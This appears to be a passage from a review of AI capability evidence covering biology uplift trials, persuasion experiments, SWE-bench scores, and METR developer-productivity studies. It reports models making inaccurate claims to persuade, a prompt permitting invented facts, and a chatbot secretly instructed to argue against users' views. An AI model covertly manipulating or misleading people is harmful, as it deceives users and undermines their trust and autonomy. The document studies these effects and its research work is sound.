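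These decisions don't show that the 2024 trials were wrong. The models had improved, and the companies were also asking a different question. In 2024 many people were reassured because no one had proved the models dangerous, while in 2025 Anthropic acted because it lacked proof of safety. Someone with the same uncertainty about a model could reach either conclusion, depending on whether they required proof that it was dangerous or proof that it was safe.

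RAND published a much more worried judgement in the same year. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Different researchers had run RAND's 2024 trial, using older models and a different method, so the 2025 paper did not mean that RAND had reversed itself. Examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but not how much better people do with it than with a search engine, which the 2024 trial had tried to measure.

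### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on the reassuring side comes from a much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 76 of them access to the internet alone and 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

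Four people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

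Other results from the trial favour AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Readers can still use it to see how large an effect the data allow, which they can't learn from the phrase "no significant difference".

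In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists in the sample did worst, with a median of 40%, while people with a strong forecasting record predicted 16%. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

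### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

Two other comparisons suggest that AI helps novices a great deal with desk-based work. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

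| Work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answering VCT questions | o3 and teams of virologists | o3 matched a top team |
| Eight sets of computer-based tasks | Novices with AI and with the internet alone | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Writing a virology protocol | Non-experts with AI and with the internet alone | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol with AI |
| Completing three core laboratory tasks | Novices with AI and with the internet alone | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

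Comparing odds makes the difference look larger than comparing how many people succeeded. If 20% of people had written a feasible protocol without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% with it, which is 2.7 times as many people. That is still a large gain, so the contrast with the laboratory needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the VCT's questions, in technical language and with the relevant details included. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to tell the model and judge whether the answer makes sense. Some knowledge is also easier to show than to describe. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

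The laboratory trial only partly supports an argument often made by sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons, that the main barrier is hands-on skill, which people learn by practice and not by reading. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because it is a delicate manual task, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Assembling DNA proved much harder than expected, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. Better models could make fewer such mistakes. The 2026 review reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments, so a repeat of the trial with current models might well turn out differently.

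The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected the change to be slow. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. But these were largely the same people who had misjudged the first trial, and they may have overcorrected.

AISI also reports that in its internal studies, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI did not publish how people without AI did on the same tasks. Determined people may also ask the model more questions and succeed more often for reasons unrelated to it. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

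Researchers have quoted the laboratory trial more carefully than many people quoted the trials of 2024. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, mentions the lack of significant uplift together with the date of the models and the trial's reduced statistical power. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes similar care with a written test. It warns that a VCT score covers only the text questions, since 172 of the 279 need images, and that the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

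### Early cautions that still hold

OpenAI warned in 2024 that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and the laboratory trial supports this. All the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, and about half also had some of the best AI models available at the time, but nearly everyone in both groups failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, but might have more time, training or skill than these novices. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

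The rarity of past biological attacks is also somewhat reassuring. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon. But almost all of those years came before capable chatbots, so the record doesn't show how rare such attacks will be when attackers can get help from AI.

RAND was right to warn that its finding might not last. The finding should now be read as applying only to two chatbots from the summer of 2023, and it is uncertain even for those two, because the trial was small and one of them refused to answer many questions.

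OpenAI's caution that nobody knew how much uplift would be dangerous has proved the hardest to resolve. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In the earlier survey, experts had raised their estimate further, from 0.3% to 1.5%, on the assumption that AI would pass a written test. o3 had passed that test by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecaster still started from 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, but their answers give policymakers little basis for deciding how much uplift is too much.

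## Persuasion: conclusions drawn from testing one factor

In spring 2024 two research teams tested how well AI models could change people's minds with a short piece of writing. One found that the best model roughly matched human writers, and the other found that making models larger improved persuasion less and less. About a year later, researchers got larger effects by changing things that both teams had kept the same. The 2024 results therefore didn't show that AI persuasion was close to its limit, though they were easy to read that way.

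### Two tests of short messages

In April 2024 Anthropic published a comparison of how persuasive five of its Claude models and human writers were. The researchers asked 3,832 people to rate their support for a claim on a seven-point scale, showed them an argument of about 250 words and then asked again. They chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Among both the small and the large models, each new generation persuaded people more than the last. The human arguments did best, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, was not statistically significant.

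The result reached the public under headlines such as Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024). The humans were ordinary study participants, and Anthropic warned that experts in persuasion might do better. The models' scores also understated their best performance, because the researchers averaged them over four prompts. The most persuasive prompt allowed the model to make up facts.

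Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested the effect of size more directly. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, and then ran an experiment with 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points on a 100-point scale. The effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model:

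gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points, whether the model is small or large. In direct comparisons, some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion.

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, since it never stops rising, though it rises ever more slowly. The researchers inferred "an imminent ceiling" from a second finding. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote clear text, kept to the topic and argued for the right side. The best models already had full marks for this, so making models larger could improve it little. The team had not planned this analysis in advance and advised readers to treat the explanation as tentative.

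They also limited the claim to single messages and to model size. The journal version's title, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), is more careful than the first version's. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers worked, headed its summary "A persuasive ceiling?", which leaves out both limits, although the text below mentions size.

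Both teams kept much of the setup fixed. Participants read one message and could not reply. Nobody had trained the models to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues used only simple prompts. They themselves suggested that larger models might have persuasive abilities that a 200-word message could not reveal.

### What happened when the other factors changed

The same lead researchers ran a much larger set of experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, which *Science* later published as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Most participants talked with a model, for nine minutes on average. The team also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

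| Change | Effect on opinion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing used in training | +1.59 | Larger models more accurate, if later training was the same |
| A conversation instead of one message | +2.94 (GPT-4o), +3.60 (GPT-4.5) | – |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | Share of accurate claims down 12.5 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.32 | Down 2.2 points |
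| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | Up 4.9 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% accurate instead of 78% |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.43 | – |

The finding about size held up reasonably well, as tenfold growth still brought only a modest gain. But the two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by more than the 3.19 points they predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing. Picking the best reply also raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

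When the researchers combined the most effective conditions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In 2024 they had estimated a ceiling of roughly 12 points for single messages. The figures come from different countries and issues, so the comparison is only approximate.

The mistake was to draw a conclusion about persuasion as a whole from a test of one factor. Persuasion depends on at least the model's size, the format, the training and the prompt, and the 2024 team varied only size. A flat curve from such a test shows that size matters little under those conditions. It doesn't show that persuasion is near its maximum, because a change of format, training or prompt may still raise it. It also doesn't show that size will remain unimportant, because large models may gain more than small ones when the format is a conversation.

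Factors can also interact in ways that are hard to predict. The instruction to use information worked well on GPT-4o in 2025. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that a similar instruction made some models more persuasive and GPT less persuasive.

The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect of how the models persuade. They were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation, but the more claims they made, the more of them tended to be wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones, though. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Anthropic had found the opposite in 2024, when it tested its fact-inventing prompt on other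 models with single messages.

### AI against expert persuaders

The claim that AI was "as persuasive as humans" also went out of date. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then had a further eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the same AI, and its lead was 4.1 points.

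The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. It normally produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With both limits in place, the AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). So AI's advantage over experts depends on a format that doesn't limit how much it writes. These were all text conversations, so they don't show how AI would compare with a person speaking face to face.

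Changing what researchers measure can change the result too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI conversations had a sizeable effect on actions such as signing real petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the information-heavy conversations that change opinions most are less effective at getting people to act.

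Most of the effect on opinions also fades. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### The 2024 elections and the effect outside trials

Some early judgements were too alarming. More than 40% of the world's population was due to vote in 2024. That June, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded that policymakers and election officials were warning that persuasive AI was an imminent threat. Many of the warnings were about fakes, such as invented recordings of candidates. In one survey of 29 countries, most people in every country worried about AI being used to manipulate public opinion.

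People did use AI in this way, as the warnings predicted, and OpenAI had already confirmed that state actors were using its models in covert influence operations. But the warnings stated the effect too confidently. Nobody has shown that an AI fake decided a national election that year. That doesn't prove the fakes had no effect, because nobody can rerun an election without them. The persuasion trials can't settle the question either, since they tested arguments, not faked recordings.

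Later trials gave new reasons for concern. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But a trial measures the effect of a persuasive conversation on people who have one. The effect on an electorate also depends on how many people have such a conversation and how long its effect lasts. Suppose 5% of voters had one as effective as those in the 2026 trials. The average shift in opinion would be about 0.6 points at first (5% of 12.9) and about 0.1 points ten months later. These are points on an opinion scale, not shares of the vote.

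The newest trial measured the effect in conditions closer to ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people in three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

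| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Hidden persuasion had a smaller effect than open conversation partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A few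 sentences in a conversation about something else are probably a weak form of persuasion.

People in the hidden-persuasion group were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. The differences were small, but a company that tried harder to persuade people would presumably lose more users.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their evidence is the best available for this kind of hidden campaign. But it doesn't support the general claim that chatbots can't persuade people secretly, because this trial also kept important factors fixed. It tested one issue, with deliberately restrained instructions and no special training for persuasion. In an earlier part of the same project, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinion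 moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and much of the change remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion may therefore work much better on subjects that users raise themselves.

How often people ask chatbots about politics can change. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in one week of September 2026. If that share grows, the field result will become a less useful guide, even if the models stay the same.

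### OpenAI's change of risk categories

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, tracked persuasion alongside cyber security, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 because, according to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The framework now covers only severe harm, which means the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people could not have caused it with the tools available in 2021.

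OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

The decision was about how to classify a risk. OpenAI did not claim that its models were bad at persuading people or had stopped improving, and it made the decision three months before Hackenburg and colleagues released their 2025 results. Anyone who cited the change as evidence that AI persuasion was weak would have misread it.

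The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category, the framework's lower tier for risks that need more study. OpenAI measures its tracked categories whenever it releases a model the framework covers, so removing persuasion ended a commitment to measurements that could have shown how fast the ability was growing.

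The subject has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations and lists harmful manipulation among the main risks it assesses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Hugging Face breach and signs that a new model had reached the critical level for cyber security prompted that decision, and neither involved persuasion.

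## Coding: why a very low first score says little about the next one

In October 2023, the best model on a new benchmark, SWE-bench, fixed about 2% of its software problems. By February 2026, leading models were passing about 80% of the tasks in a cleaned-up version, and OpenAI had stopped reporting results on that version. The 2% figure was accurate when published, but a reader in 2023 could not have told from a score so close to zero whether the next one would be 3% or 30%.

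### From 2% to 80%

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, from 12 popular open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code, and has to write a patch that resolves the issue. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the human developers' fix and doesn't break anything that worked before. The projects average 438,000 lines of code and the human fixes changed about 33, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the job.

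Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, resolving 45 issues, or 1.96%. The set-up partly explains the low score. The researchers used a simple text search to choose which files the model would see, and at one setting the search missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. When they gave Claude 2 the right files, it resolved 4.8%. When they also cut out most of the code that didn't need changing, it resolved 5.9%. The model had to write its patch from the code it was shown, without exploring the project or running any code.

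OpenAI later found that some of the tasks were unfair, for instance because the tests rejected correct fixes. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500, which OpenAI released with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The best models of early 2025 could resolve 40% to 52% of these 500, according to METR (2026).

| Date | Version | Leading score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Original, files chosen by text search | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
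| 2024 | Original, files chosen by text search | 3.79% (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Early 2025 | Verified | 40% to 52% |
| August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% |

Better models explain only part of the jump in the middle of the table. The Verified tasks are fairer, and by 2025 testers were running models as agents, which can search a project and try out their changes.

### How steady progress can look sudden

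SWE-bench had a floor effect in 2023, meaning that it was so hard for the models of the time that real differences between them hardly showed in the score. The logistic curve, a standard way to relate ability to test results, shows why:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *x* is the model's ability relative to the test's difficulty, in log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 2% has odds of 1 to 49, or log-odds of −3.89.

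Suppose that models gain about 1.69 log-odds every six months, which multiplies the odds of success by about 5.44 each time.

| Months after the first test | Odds of success | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | – |
| 6 | 0.11 | 10% | +8 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 38% | +28 |
| 18 | 3.29 | 77% | +39 |
| 24 | 17.9 | 95% | +18 |

Ability grows at a constant rate, but the score rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The slope of the curve at a score *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small gain in ability raises a score of 50% about thirteen times as much as it raises a score of 2%. Someone who saw only the first two rows might expect 18% at twelve months, less than half the figure in the table.

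Among real scores at the bottom of the scale, a small gap in points can be a large gap in odds. With the same text search, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2 by less than two points, but its odds of success were almost twice as high. The same improvement in odds would have taken a model from 50% to 66%. OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 had scored 0.17%, also less than two points behind Claude 2, whose odds were nearly twelve times as high.

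The steady gain in this example is an assumption. A single score of 2% is equally compatible with no further progress, and some tests do stay near zero for years. The smooth shape is also an assumption, because it depends on the tasks being well spread in difficulty. Scores on a test with only very easy and very hard tasks would rise, stall for a while and perhaps rise again.

### Trouble at the top of the scale

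Progress on Verified slowed in late 2025, when the best score rose by only six points in six months. The logistic curve predicts a slowdown near the top, but OpenAI suspected that the test was at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks were flawed. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

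That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the audit was sound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had said it was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had problems. So an early assessment of the test was wrong, as were early assessments of the models.

If models always failed those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then mean going from 90% of the sound tasks to 97%, much faster progress than the raw scores suggest. But models did not always fail them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on remembered release notes for the software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the human fixes or task descriptions from memory, because the material was public and had entered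 their training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of them have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass, so flaws can raise a score as well as lower it.

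In log-odds, the Pro scores rose by about 1.95 per six months, while the Verified scores had risen by 0.35 in six months. Both benchmarks test the repair and extension of real software, so this difference is a good reason not to treat the 1.69 in the example as fixed. OpenAI named no replacement for Pro, but it asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models, instead of adapting old project records. METR's time horizons, which rely on task length, offer another approach.

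### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

In July 2025, when models could already resolve about half of the Verified tasks, METR published a trial of 16 experienced developers that seemed to contradict the benchmark. Becker and colleagues had the developers predict how long each task would take with and without AI, before a coin flip decided whether they could use it. The tasks came from open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. When the developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

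| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The developers' error is harder to dismiss, because they still believed that AI had saved them time after weeks of working with and without it.

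Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' overoptimism about AI, their deep knowledge of the projects and the projects' size. AI might have sped up a programmer who was new to a small project.

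The researchers put "Early-2025 AI" in the paper's title and wrote that future models might well speed up developers even in this setting. Many people who retold the result left out the date. Fortune wrote of the developers that "the technology slowed them down". In March 2026, the blogger Dubach (2026) listed as a key takeaway that experienced developers "using AI took 19% longer", without saying which AI. Another version of the same post does qualify the result correctly, saying that the slowdown is "not a current verdict on experienced developers generally". In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the trial's participants found the result plausible for early 2025 but expected people to misinterpret it.

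### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

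METR doesn't trust these estimates, partly because some developers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

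When developers hold back tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is too small. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for a third of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 17%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it can't say by how much.

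People repeated this result, too, without its qualifications. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. The figure came from ten people, and METR had said the data were unreliable.

The newer evidence is a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The survey is weak evidence about the size of the gain, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and the first trial had shown how badly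 developers can misjudge their own speed.

### Whether benchmark scores overstate usefulness

A sceptic could argue that the rise from 2% to 80% never mattered much, because models can pass tests without being useful. The 2025 trial partly supports this. It included the time people spent on prompting, waiting and checking, which benchmarks leave out, and it covered large projects with unwritten standards that automatic tests don't check.

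METR then tested this by asking four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches. The reviewers did not know who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had already adopted. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the reviewers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, and others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the problem.

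So a score of 60% on Verified did not mean that a model could do 60% of a maintainer's repairs. But the models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, and METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems. Reviewers accepted more patches from newer models. The acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but this difference is uncertain and mostly disappears when METR includes only the models that were the best at their release. The sceptic is right about how useful the models were in 2025, but the evidence that their usefulness grew more slowly than their scores is weak.

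### What the share of AI-written code can establish

AI companies now publish figures from their own work, which avoid the artificial conditions of a benchmark. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September the share was above 90%, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site that cites Anthropic's stock market filing. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing it.

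These figures show that professional programmers use AI for most of their code and keep the results, which would be hard to explain if the tools of 2026 were as unhelpful as those in the 2025 trial. They don't show how much more the companies get done. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a response to an earlier claim by the company's chief executive, points out that the share depends heavily on which code is counted, and that even a true 90% is less impressive than it sounds. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it will soon stop rising even if AI keeps making programmers more productive.

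Anthropic also reports how much code each engineer produces. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024, which the company itself calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to work out the real gain with a standard economic model:

gain in output = (gain in code)^β

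Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If it was half, eight times the code means 2.83 times the output. This figure stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code substitutes for the rest of a researcher's work. It depends more on β. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development, and a β of 30% would give only 1.87 times the output. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. Kwa shows that a plausible correction for this would reduce the gain to about two, and settles on roughly 2.5.

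For the third quarter of 2026, 金融界 gives a much higher figure, with each engineer contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The same formula then gives a gain of 6.7, but the result ranges from 3.7 to 12.2 under the same range of assumptions about substitution. Kwa's result was stable only because the code gain happened to be close to eight, so we learn less about productivity from the larger figure. Code may also have been counted differently, since one figure refers to merged code and the other to contributions.

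Writing code is also only part of building an AI model. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that the share was zero in February. The 26% is far below Claude's share of the code, but a single early measurement would not have shown the rise from zero to a quarter in six months. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put the 90% in its headline next to Anthropic's view that a drastic acceleration is imminent. The acceleration may come, but the share of code is weak evidence for it.

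The share of code that AI writes can be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a lab's progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The effect may have grown quickly, or the two statements may measure different things.

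## How a dated test result becomes a claim about AI in general

METR put "Early-2025 AI" in the title of its developer trial, but other people left out the date when they retold the result. In many academic papers, the researchers leave out such details themselves. They test one model on one date with particular settings, then write an abstract about what "AI" or "large language models" can do.

### What disappears at each step

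*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical study of GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. Researchers ask it to diagnose clinical cases without web search, other tools or a reasoning mode (which lets a model work through a problem before answering), and it does badly. The table tracks the result as others repeat it, with an invented policy document added as the last step.

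| Step | Wording | What readers can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search, did badly on the test cases | – |
| Abstract | "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" | Which model the researchers tested, when and with what settings |
| Headline | "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" | That the study covered only language models |
| Policy document | "A 2026 study found that AI cannot diagnose patients" | That the model was two years old |

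A dated result can become a general claim without anyone being dishonest. The researchers report a real result, the journalist shortens it, and the official cites the year of publication, which readers may assume is also the year of the AI tested. If the methods section also omits the exact version, an official who goes back to the paper can't tell which one was tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor studied the first step in this chain, from the experiment to the abstract, and how old or weak the tested models were. They did not trace a real result through the whole chain.

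### Measuring the distance to the frontier

Researchers rarely test their models on the same tasks, so Gringras and Salahshoor needed a common scale. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from scores on 41 benchmarks. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. It uses the same logistic curve as the SWE-bench example, where *x* was the model's ability relative to the test's difficulty, and calculates *x* from three estimates:

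*x* = *α*(*C* − *D*)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if results from other models link their benchmarks.

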